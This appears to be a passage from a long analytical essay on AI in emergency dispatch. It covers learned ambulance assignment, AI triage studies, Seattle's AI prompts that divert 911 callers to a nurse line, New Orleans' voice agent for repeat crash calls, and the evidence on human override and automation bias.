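A learned model can take more into account than these formulas do, such as where calls have come from in the past few hours and which busy ambulances are about to finish nearby. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, trained one on emergency calls from San Francisco. They first used a computer to work out which ambulance should have gone where on past days, given the time and place of every call. They then trained the model to imitate those choices using only what a dispatcher could have known at the time.

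These training examples come from days on which every earlier decision was perfect, so they contain few badly covered districts. After its first poor decision, the model faces situations unlike any in its training, and its errors can compound. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer therefore added examples in which a cruder rule had run the fleet for a while before the perfect decisions began. The extra examples helped when the simulated city had 25 ambulances, but with 50 the model generally did better without them.

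Over two weeks of test data, the best models reduced the average response time by up to 28% with 50 ambulances, about as many as San Francisco has. With 25, the gains over the two standard rules were 13% and 8% at night, but only 7% and 2% in the busy afternoon hours. The model therefore helped least when the service was most stretched, which makes sense because there is little to choose between when only one or two ambulances are free.

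Guigues and colleagues instead modeled each station as a queue and calculated in advance how often it would run out of ambulances with one, two or more on hand. Their rules send each newly free ambulance to the station where it reduces that risk most, after allowing for how serious each type of emergency is. The rules outperformed nine published alternatives in most of the team's tests on data from a large city. People wrote these rules too, so a learned model can justify being harder to inspect only if it beats a strong written rule, not just the habit of sending the nearest ambulance.

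*Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) finds that, when travel times are uncertain, dispatching by fixed territory selects the best depot in only about 56% of runs. *Learning to dispatch volunteers to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* trains a model in a simulation of Auckland to choose which nearby volunteers to alert, and when to try another if nobody has accepted.

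All these results for learned assignment come from simulations. In the San Francisco model, ambulances drove in straight lines at 30 kilometers an hour and took every patient to the nearest hospital, and all calls had the same urgency. A simulation also has a perfect record of which ambulances are free, something London's dispatchers lacked in 1992. Shorter average response times also do not necessarily make patients healthier. Guigues and colleagues note that faster arrival improves survival in cardiac arrest, but studies of other emergencies have often found no significant link.

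A field trial would be harder to run than MADLAD. Randomizing one call at a time would not work, because moving an ambulance for one patient changes where it is for the next patient, who may be in the comparison group. A service would have to switch the whole fleet between methods, perhaps by the day or week, and run the trial long enough to average out good and bad weeks. Flevoland's pilot could have done this with little extra effort by alternating weeks with and without the arrows.

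### Triage at the hospital door

Emergency departments have a similar queue, and their triage nurses can examine the patient. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes a study of 174,648 visits at three sites, led by Andrew Taylor, in which nurses saw the recommendation of a *random forest*, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. Nurses using the tool identified 83.1% of the patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8%, and the median time from arrival to a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8, according to the software vendor iatroX.

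The gain in identifying the sickest patients is similar to MADLAD's, on far more patients. But Taylor's team compared periods before and after the tool arrived, so changes in staffing or crowding could explain part of the improvements, especially the shorter wait. The figure for critical patients also means little without the number of false alarms. Commercial interests are another reason for an independent test. Taylor co-wrote a later economic evaluation with Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. Three of its eight authors, including Levin, work for the diagnostics company Danaher.

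Boğa (2026) reports much larger effects in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, a randomized study from Istanbul that assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system or one of two conventional ones. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with the widely used Manchester system, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%. Preventing that many deaths through better triage alone would be extraordinary, and the study has a single author, so other hospitals should try to reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

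Many hospital models predict something other than urgency. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven New York hospitals in which a model predicted which patients would be admitted. Adding the predictions of more than 500 nurses did not make it significantly more accurate. Such predictions can help a hospital prepare beds, but they are less useful for deciding whom to treat first. A patient with a broken hip will certainly be admitted but can wait longer than one with a severe allergic reaction, who may go home the same day. In the Uppsala data from 2016 to 2018, the hospital admitted about half of the patients at every priority from 1A to 2B.

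## AI that diverts or answers emergency calls

Every patient in the Swedish trial was already waiting for an ambulance, and the model affected only who got the next one. In Seattle, a learning system influences whether a caller joins the queue for an ambulance. Since December 2023, software from Corti, which also made Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model, has monitored every medical call to 911, the US emergency number. It prompts dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line. Other American centers use voice agents, which talk to callers themselves. The agencies say these systems reduce their staff's workload, but they have published little about what happened to the callers.

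### How Seattle diverts callers

Seattle's dispatchers began transferring some callers with minor problems to a nurse line in 2022. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs the line from Texas. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send callers to a clinic in an Uber, or order an ambulance. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the city council that the department had a limited number of units to send.

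This is a reasonable idea because phone triage often overstates urgency. It keeps ambulances free, and a nurse who speaks to the caller may notice something the dispatcher missed. But the department also changed its contract with AMR, which normally faces penalties if its ambulances arrive late. The contract now exempts ambulances ordered by the nurses from both the time standards and the tracking, so a caller who turns out to need one may wait for hours without the city knowing.

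In 2019 the department agreed to share call recordings with Corti. At first it used the company's AI only to check completed calls, of which its own staff could review just a small percentage. Four years later, the software began prompting dispatchers during live calls. When it detects a call that seems suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. Scoggins said the software responds to the caller's words, pace and tone. The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year in total but could not give Beekman a detailed breakdown.

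The department did not tell callers about the AI, and it confirmed the practice only in May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking. The city also did not assess the AI under its surveillance ordinance, which covers technology that observes or analyzes people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. "I don't know how you escape a surveillance review," the privacy attorney Jevan Hutson told Beekman. The city auditor's office did give the department's ordinary dispatch software such a review. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022) describes how that software recommends which units to send. Since the older software also only advises dispatchers, the AI's advisory role doesn't explain why the city did not review it.

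### What the prompts changed

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected this to 32%. Beekman's report gives no comparison period for either figure. If the figures measure the number of calls transferred rather than the share, some of the increase may come from Seattle's rising number of 911 calls.

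Even a precise figure would be weak evidence of whether the prompts are good for patients. By the department's description, the prompts suggest transfers but never advise against them. If dispatchers follow any of these suggestions, diversions will rise, whether or not the extra callers belong on the nurse line.

The callers who matter most for judging the prompts are those whom dispatchers would not otherwise have transferred. Suppose dispatchers used to transfer 100 callers a week, of whom 1% needed an ambulance urgently, and the prompts add 32 callers, of whom 5% need one urgently. The overall rate is then 2.6 in 132, or about 2%, which looks acceptable. But the average doesn't show that the added callers are five times as likely as the others to need an ambulance urgently.

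Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. At a 2025 symposium he reported that this had not happened. One possible reason is that dispatchers who already liked the nurse line followed more of the prompts. If one dispatcher transferred 10 of every 100 callers and another transferred 4, a 32% increase for both would raise those numbers to about 13 and 5, widening the gap from 6 to 8.

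At the same symposium, Sayre said the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The published results give limited support for that conclusion. The department changed how many callers it diverted, but in May 2026 it had no measures to share that showed whether callers were better or worse off. A wrong transfer would also do more harm to sicker patients.

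Officials told the council in September 2026 that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but did not immediately give details. The most informative evaluation would hide a random share of the prompts, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts, and follow up the callers in both groups. The researchers would need to know who later got an ambulance, how long it took, and who went into hospital or died. AMR holds some of this information, and the city does not collect it.

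### What it means that dispatchers decide

The department's main defense is that a trained dispatcher makes every decision and that nobody penalizes dispatchers for ignoring the prompts. If so, this is a real safeguard. City of Long Beach describes an AI tool in California that scores how dispatchers handle every 911 call, and the scores count toward their evaluations. That tool rates things like tone and follow-up questions and doesn't suggest diversions. But if a service scored its staff on whether they agreed with a model's prompts, ignoring one could count against them even without a formal penalty.

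Dispatchers' freedom to ignore prompts also helps explain why the prompts did not make them more consistent. If a department leaves each decision to its staff, software can even out their differences only if they come to agree with it. They would have good reason to agree if they could see that its suggestions worked out well. Seattle's dispatchers are unlikely to find out, because the city doesn't follow callers after transferring them to the nurse line, so a dispatcher may not know whether any of them later went to intensive care.

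Council member Rob Saka said that humans must "remain in the loop, end to end in the journey," according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). In Seattle, a person is involved at the start of the call and a nurse in the middle, but the city does not check how the call ends. Scoggins told the council that AMR was responsible for tracking these calls because "they are now out of our system."

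Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track the waits for ambulances that nurses order and to consider time standards for them. Some other cities with nurse lines already do both. Seattle may take longer to do so, because AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract ends. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked for one.

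### The lawsuit over a 2022 call

Some accounts link the AI to the death of Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old who called 911 in 2022. After a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and called back several times. Her estate, which sued the city and AMR, says she died without receiving care. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

*Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents that is labelled as AI-written, describes the AI as contributing to delayed responses and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". But when Hogan called, the department used Corti's AI only on completed calls. It turned on the live prompts at least eleven months later, so they can't have influenced her transfer.

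The case is still relevant to the prompts because it shows what can happen to a caller after a wrong transfer. Her wait was acceptable under an exemption in AMR's contract, which still applies to callers whom dispatchers now transfer after a prompt. Her repeated calls could have been a warning. A service could have its software flag anyone who calls 911 again after a transfer, so that a dispatcher reviews the case from the beginning.

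### A warning from 2019

The Seattle Times reported in November 2026 that a technology officer in the city government had warned the department about the AI in 2019. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of the story, she knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias by race and gender, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but little seems to have come of them. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo mentioned accents and disabilities, and that experts now want the department to suspend the AI until it completes a public evaluation.

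The concern was well founded, though the memo is not evidence that the prompts are biased. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, explains that speech software can work less well for people with regional or foreign accents, people in certain age groups, and people whose disabilities affect their speech. Developers can't know how well it works for each group unless they test it on that group.

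The consequences of an error depend on what the software is for. If Copenhagen's model misinterprets a caller's words and misses a cardiac arrest, no alert appears and the dispatcher carries on with the usual questions. If Seattle's software fails to pick up the words "chest" or "can't breathe", the rest of the call may suggest a minor complaint, and the software may prompt the dispatcher to send the patient elsewhere. Pace and tone could also mislead the software. A caller who speaks slowly because of a stroke, or stays calm to avoid frightening a child, might make the emergency sound less urgent than it is.

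Evaluators could compare callers who turned out to be equally ill to see whether prompts appeared more often for some groups. They should check dispatchers' own transfers in the same way. People also misunderstand accents, so a fair test would show whether the software makes existing differences between groups larger or smaller.

### New Orleans and repeat calls about crashes

In August 2026 the Shreveport Times, a Louisiana newspaper, reported that New Orleans would use AI instead of people to answer 911 calls. National media repeated the story, and worried residents called the mayor's office. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 center, denied the report, and the newspaper apologized, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026). But officials confirmed that a voice agent had been answering some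 911 calls since fall 2023.

The agent deals with a problem London also had in 1992, when repeat calls kept new callers waiting. WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* quotes OPCD's director, Karl Fasold, as saying that each car accident brings in 20 or more calls. Someone reporting a heart attack could have to wait behind all of them.

OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) explains the procedure:

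1. The agent answers only if every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a crash that somebody has already reported.
2. It gives the crash's location and asks whether the caller is calling about it.
3. If the caller responds with anything except "yes", in any language, the call returns to the queue for a person.
4. If the caller says yes, the agent explains that the center knows about the crash. Anyone who was involved or has more information should stay on the line, and others may hang up.

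This software decides, while Seattle's only recommends, yet this design may well be safer. It asks one question in one situation, and most misunderstandings lead to a person, because callers who are too frightened to speak, or whom the agent can't understand, go back to the queue. The main danger is a mistaken "yes". A driver might witness a second crash around the corner from the first, confirm that they are calling about "the accident", and hang up. An injured passenger might also answer yes and miss the instruction to stay on the line.

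Sources differ on when the agent answers. Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a reprint from the city's newspaper, reports that every call from within 200 meters goes straight to the agent. OPCD's explainer, the WWL interview and Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, all say this happens only when no call-taker is free. The difference matters to a caller with an unrelated emergency. They lose little by speaking to the agent while every call-taker is busy, provided they keep their place in the queue, but if a call-taker is free, the agent just delays them.

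Fasold estimated that the agent saves at least two hours of call-takers' time a day, but OPCD has not published data to support this. If a repeat call takes a minute, two hours is about 120 calls, or the repeats from six crashes. That would be a worthwhile saving for a center that Fasold says is about 40% short of full staffing.

The known example of a difficult call comes from the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd. According to Government Technology, the agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and for about 20 seconds the center's records classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash. A human call-taker could have made the same mistake with so little information. It is unclear why the agent answered at all, because OPCD's rules allow it to do so only if someone has already reported a crash nearby. Someone may have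 done so, for instance by radio. The episode still shows the weakness of using distance to identify repeat calls, since something much worse can happen at the same spot as a crash or look like one at first.

### Voice agents on non-emergency lines

More centers use voice agents on non-emergency lines, where people report noise, ask about towed cars or want general information. In Washington State, Snohomish County's agent, AVA, answers these calls and flags possible emergencies so a person can take over immediately, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish 911 now using AI to field calls*. The county's non-emergency calls had risen by 90% in five years. A second program, CORA, helps staff track details during emergency calls but does not talk to callers. Kitsap County has also introduced an agent, and GeekWire reports that the Tri-Cities area is launching a similar system.

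Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts planned an agent that speaks several languages, Firehouse reported in August 2026. In Lake County, Indiana, an agent also named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

New Orleans is preparing an AI agent for 311, its line for city services. The agent will answer requests for information, which make up about half of 311 calls. Fasold told Axios he was comfortable using AI there "because if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience" (*No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, 2026). He said a mistake on a 911 call could kill someone.

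People don't always know which line they need. A woman whose father has chest pain might call a non-emergency number because he insists it is only indigestion and she doesn't want to waste an ambulance. She might begin by asking when a clinic opens, which doesn't suggest an emergency, so the AI agent has to notice when she mentions that he looks gray and is sweating.

A voice agent typically turns speech into text, generates a reply and reads it aloud. It can detect an emergency by looking for particular words, using a model to judge the meaning of the whole conversation, or asking every caller at the start whether anyone is in danger. It then has to pass the call to a person, preferably with the address and a summary so the caller needn't start again. The agent may detect the danger late or not at all, the call may drop during the transfer, or the caller may be put at the back of a queue.

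The New Orleans crash agent hands off the call unless the caller clearly confirms one thing. Callers to a non-emergency line ask about hundreds of subjects, so an agent there can't be that strict and normally keeps the call unless it detects a problem. If it misunderstands the woman's description of her father, it may keep telling her about the clinic.

For this reason, such agents should transfer calls on even a very slight suspicion of an emergency. A false alarm does little harm, because it only gives staff a call they would have answered before the agent was introduced. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 callers to a non-emergency line have a true emergency. The table compares two invented settings of the same agent.

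| Setting | Emergencies missed | Calls transferred to staff | Calls the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95% of emergencies, transfers 10% of other calls | 5 | 1,085 | 8,915 |
| Detects 99% of emergencies, transfers 30% of other calls | 1 | 3,069 | 6,931 |

The second setting misses one emergency instead of five and still spares staff more than two-thirds of the calls. Managers may be tempted to choose the first because it makes the agent look more productive. A manager who reports only how many calls the agent handled will count the four extra missed emergencies as successes.

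### Measuring missed emergencies

None of these agencies appears to have published how often its agent misses an emergency. OPCD says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the crash agent but gives no error rate. Lake County's figure of 35,000 calls measures how much its agent is used, and the agent could have missed no emergencies or dozens among those calls.

Listening to a random sample of calls is the obvious way to check for missed emergencies, but it provides little information unless the sample is very large. If reviewers listen to 1,000 calls and find no missed emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, based on a common rule of thumb that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3 divided by the number of cases. At that rate, 35,000 calls would include about 100 missed emergencies.

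The sample is even less informative about what share of emergencies the agent detects. If 1% of callers have an emergency, the 1,000 calls will include only about ten. An agent that misses a quarter of all emergencies would catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Reviewers would find more of the agent's mistakes by matching the phone numbers and addresses of callers it handled alone against emergency incidents over the next 24 hours, then listening to the recordings of any matches. This would miss patients who gave up or went to hospital by car, so the center should also ring back a random sample of the callers the agent handled alone. Actors could call with scripted emergencies, in different accents and with a television on in the background, to test rare cases before a real patient calls with one. For calls that the agent transferred, the center should record the time from the first sign of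 danger until a person spoke to the caller.

Such figures would help many agencies beyond the first few. Carey's figure of 42% of US centers using or considering AI comes from the *State of AI in Public Safety* survey. Its 740 respondents were individual professionals, so some centers may be counted more than once. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The respondents broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers. Many of their centers are still deciding what to buy and could ask vendors for measured rates of missed emergencies before signing a contract.

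## When human override improves decisions

Seattle's fire department defends its AI prompts by pointing out that a trained dispatcher makes every decision. Dispatchers in the Swedish trial also made the final decisions. An override, a human decision that departs from the software's recommendation, protects patients only if people override at the right moments. We can use the Swedish results to estimate whether the dispatchers did.

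### The cases where person and model disagree

When a dispatcher agrees with the model, it makes no difference who has the final say. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if, in the cases where the two disagree, the person is right more often than the model. If staff override a share *d* of recommendations, and in those cases the person is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, overriding changes overall accuracy by

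*d*(*h* − *m*)

A dispatcher can improve the decisions of a model that is more accurate than they are overall. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a dispatcher working alone would be right 70% of the time. The dispatcher overrides only 5 recommendations in 100, each time because of something the caller said. The dispatcher is right in 3 of those 5 cases, and the model would have been right in 1, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If the dispatcher always used their own choice, accuracy would fall to 70%.

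People often override algorithms at the wrong moments. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to correct its least accurate recommendations.

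### What the Swedish overrides cost

Dispatchers who saw the Swedish model's recommendation followed it in 80.9% of comparisons, and 68.3% of their choices were correct by the trial's measure, NEWS. Spangler and colleagues estimated that full compliance would have raised this to 72.2%. The difference of 3.9 points can only come from the 19.1% of comparisons in which dispatchers overrode the model. In those, the model's choice was correct more often by

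3.9 / 19.1 ≈ 20 percentage points

The model made about 26 more correct choices than the dispatchers across the 126 overrides. If exactly one of the two choices was correct each time, the model was right in 76 cases and the dispatchers in 50. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to luck alone, although the missing vital signs make this conclusion less certain.

The red and orange confidence marks made no significant difference to compliance, although following every red recommendation would have been right 78.5% of the time and following every orange one only 67.4%. The researchers also estimated the result if dispatchers had followed all the red recommendations and kept their own decisions on the orange ones. Accuracy would have been 71.8%, nearly as high as with full compliance. From these percentages we can work out roughly where the overrides did damage:

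| Recommendation | Comparisons | Overrides | Net correct choices lost | Model's lead in overridden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (higher confidence) | 285 | 52 | 23 | 44 points |
| Orange (lower confidence) | 375 | 74 | 3 | 4 points |
| All | 660 | 126 | 26 | 20 points |

Overriding an orange recommendation had almost no downside, while overriding a red one was usually a mistake by the trial's measure. Dispatchers may not have known this, since they had little chance to learn which patients turned out to be sickest. The color may also have misled them, because red indicated certainty here but usually means danger on a control-room screen.

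The full-compliance analysis does not establish that dispatchers should have followed every recommendation. The researchers had not planned it in advance, and it compares real decisions with hypothetical ones. Crews also measured the vital signs of passed-over patients later, so if a patient got worse while waiting, the override can look like a mistake even if it was right at the time.

NEWS may also leave out information the nurses had. The model prioritized patients with breathing difficulty or fever more often than the dispatchers did, and NEWS gives points for fast breathing and high temperature. If a dispatcher instead chose a patient in terrible pain with nearly normal vital signs, the choice would have counted as an error in the trial, though many people would agree with it.

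The trial also left out many of the cases where people could have helped most, such as those that dispatchers excluded because of distance or cold. These exclusions were in effect overrides too, and probably good ones, but the 126 don't include them.

Finally, the percentages count all errors equally. If most of the 76 mistakes meant passing over a patient whose NEWS was one point higher, while one of the 50 good overrides saved someone who was about to collapse, the overrides would have done more good than harm. A trial this small can't rule that out. If one override in 500 prevents a disaster, a sample of 126 has only about a 22% chance of including at least one such case.

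### What a dispatcher needs in order to override

The table lists six things that make an override usable and shows whether London's dispatchers had each one when the control room changed over on 26 October 1992.

| Requirement | What happens without it | London on 26 October 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Advice becomes an order | Missing: staff could assign only the ambulances that the software proposed |
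| Time | Staff accept whatever is on the screen | Missing once the queues grew |
| Independent information | Staff can't see that the record is wrong | Mostly missing: no paper records and little voice contact |
| Skill | Staff override at the wrong moments | Weakened: much of the training was months old |
| A quick control | Agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing | Missing: checks and corrections were slow |
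| No penalty | Agreeing is safer for the employee | Unclear |

The earlier semi-manual method had allowed overrides, so London's managers removed a working safeguard when they replaced the paper system. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry described a culture of "fear of failure" and found that many staff and managers thought they couldn't challenge deadlines set by top management. It did not report that anyone was penalized for overriding the software.

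Information is independent of a recommendation only if the recommendation was not based on it. The Swedish model uses the nurses' notes, so a dispatcher who rereads them is mostly checking the model against its own inputs. A nurse who remembers that the caller was struggling to finish her sentences, but didn't type it, can tell the dispatcher something new. Their conversation is therefore valuable, even though the tool saves time partly by shortening it.

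The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on algorithms is mixed. *Discretion in the Loop* cites a study in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists, describes the research on time pressure as inconclusive. The evidence on effort is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when the correction took extra work.

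At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, managers worked with the nurses' union to assure nurses that they would not get into trouble for overriding a triage tool, TechTarget reports. The article also describes a nurse who disagreed with the tool about how ill a patient was and saw the patient have a seizure 20 minutes later. Stories like this can undo some of the assurance, because staff will remember an override that went wrong but won't talk about the patient who was fine because a nurse ignored the software. If a patient dies, a dispatcher who followed the model can also point to its recommendation, while one who overrode it has to defend the choice alone.

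### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Staff can also rely on a system too little, as Copenhagen's dispatchers may have done with the cardiac arrest alerts.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) show in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that it is hard to notice when a trusted system is failing. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI advising them had been 96% accurate in tests, but lowered its accuracy after every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

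Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to answer before seeing the advice. These first answers did not get significantly worse, so the advice must have caused most of the drop. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline unprompted, and only 18 did when asked directly. Those who answered first lost confidence in their unaided answers, although these were as good as before. The final stage was extreme, since few real systems go from excellent to always wrong within an hour. A slower decline might be even harder to notice.

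Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

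People trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which doctors could consult ChatGPT about written cases. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in AI, yet those whose advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than the others, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

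A dispatcher can't examine the patient, and so has a harder time checking advice than these doctors, who could replay the recording or reread the case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

A tool that causes automation bias can still be worth having. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people read X-ray examinations before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Accuracy rose 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's error rate, the feedback would improve accuracy overall as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%.

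### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that such policies can do harm. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction. Green cites evidence that people override good advice and accept bad advice, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations, and that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

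Green's second point is that promising that a person will catch errors lets an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject, and blame the person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks an agency that expects its staff to override a tool constantly should improve the tool or stop using it.

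The argument applies fairly well to Seattle's reliance on dispatchers for the final decision, and to London managers blaming ambulance crews for the 1992 system's problems.

One objection to Green's evidence is that it comes largely from artificial settings. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine paid members of the public to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. This pattern weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but the heart-sound and mammogram experiments tested people with medical training on medical tasks and still found large effects.

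Even a poor human check on an AI can be better than none. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When their AI was wrong every time, participants were still right in 58% of cases, which met the first standard but not the second. The Swedish dispatchers met only the second standard, because they chose better with the tool than dispatchers did without it, but worse than the tool would have done by itself.

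Green would require agencies to show in advance that a tool is suitable and that staff make better decisions with it, and then to win public approval. The proposal doesn't remove people from decisions. The Swedish trial is the kind of evidence agencies would need, at least for one narrow task. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to services that promise human oversight without testing it.

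### How far staff should defer

The first argument for deferring more to the tool is that overrides leave some patients waiting. The Swedish tool could have raised accuracy by an estimated 9.7 points, from 62.5% to 72.2%, but dispatchers achieved only 5.8 points of that gain. About 40% of the possible gain was lost because staff trusted their own judgment over the tool's better judgment. In the Mount Sinai study of hospital admissions, nurses alone were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to Epocrates. Adding the nurses' predictions did not improve on the model, so the nurses seem to have had little useful information for that prediction that the model lacked. Unrestricted overrides also make a patient's place in the queue depend more on who is on shift.

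Waiting for staff to learn when to trust the tool may not help. Over almost four years, the Swedish researchers found no sign that dispatchers in the group without scores were getting better at choosing. Compliance with the tool did not rise either, and the estimated odds that dispatchers would follow it fell by 2% a month. That decline could be chance (p = 0.07), but if real, it would more than halve the odds over the whole trial.

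The argument for firm human authority is that a model has only the information somebody entered. A mistake in its rules or data can also affect every similar patient, while different dispatchers make different mistakes. Some people also override well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in court, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers then trained a model with extra details from the case files, such as whether the defendant was homeless. It predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' less accurately, which suggests that the better judges were using real information that the algorithm lacked. A rule requiring everyone to follow the algorithm would prevent such people from improving on its recommendations.

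A dispatch service would struggle to identify such people. If 20 dispatchers had shared the 126 Swedish overrides equally, each would have made about six in almost four years, too few to tell skill from luck.

The risk of a malfunction is a weaker argument for case-by-case overrides than it seems. Suppose overrides lower accuracy by 3.9 points while the Swedish model works. Suppose also that when it breaks, it picks patients at random and is right 55.7% of the time, but dispatchers notice at once and return to their unaided accuracy of 62.5%. Overrides then raise accuracy by 6.8 points, so they would improve accuracy overall only if the model were broken more than about 36% of the time. Schlicker's participants mostly didn't notice the failure, and overrides gain less when dispatchers miss it. A service would do better to monitor the model centrally and give a supervisor the power to switch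 it off.

Staff need the power to overrule any recommendation because, in rare cases, a person can tell that a patient is in danger when the model misses it. But when staff are ranking lower-priority patients and the model is confident, it is reasonable to expect them to have a specific reason for an override, such as "she sounds much worse than the notes suggest", rather than a general feeling that the other patient should go first. The case for human authority is stronger when software suggests sending a caller away from the ambulance queue, because a mistake there may leave nobody watching the patient.

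### Three ways to arrange the decision

A service can have staff decide before they see the score. This should protect independent judgment, and it helped in earlier experiments that Green cites, but it did not help in the heart-sound experiment. When the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Deciding first would also use up much of the time the Swedish tool saved. Its one clear advantage is that it gives the service a record of what staff would have done unaided. The service can then check how often the advice turned a right choice into a wrong one, which is a standard way to measure automation bias.

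Another option is to let the model raise a priority but never lower it. If the model stops working, patients keep the priority that a person gave them, and the software never moves a patient to a lower category. But other patients may still wait longer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 callers are urgent, and nurses give a high priority to 80 of them and to 300 of the others. The model then raises 10 of the 20 urgent patients the nurses missed, along with 60 who are not urgent. This halves the number of missed emergencies, but the high-priority group grows from 380 to 450, so the 80 urgent patients the nurses had already identified compete with more people for the same ambulances. The rule also does nothing to reduce over-triage, the more common error in most services. It does not work for ranking a queue, because moving one patient up always moves another down.

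In the third design, *a second person reviews disagreements*. At the Swedish trial's rate of about 40 comparisons a month, dispatchers would have overridden the tool about eight times a month, including only about three overrides of red recommendations. Reviewing just those three would take little staff time and cover the overrides that did most of the damage. The reviewer should be able to talk to the nurse who took the call, and should have a minute or two at most, after which the dispatcher's choice stands.

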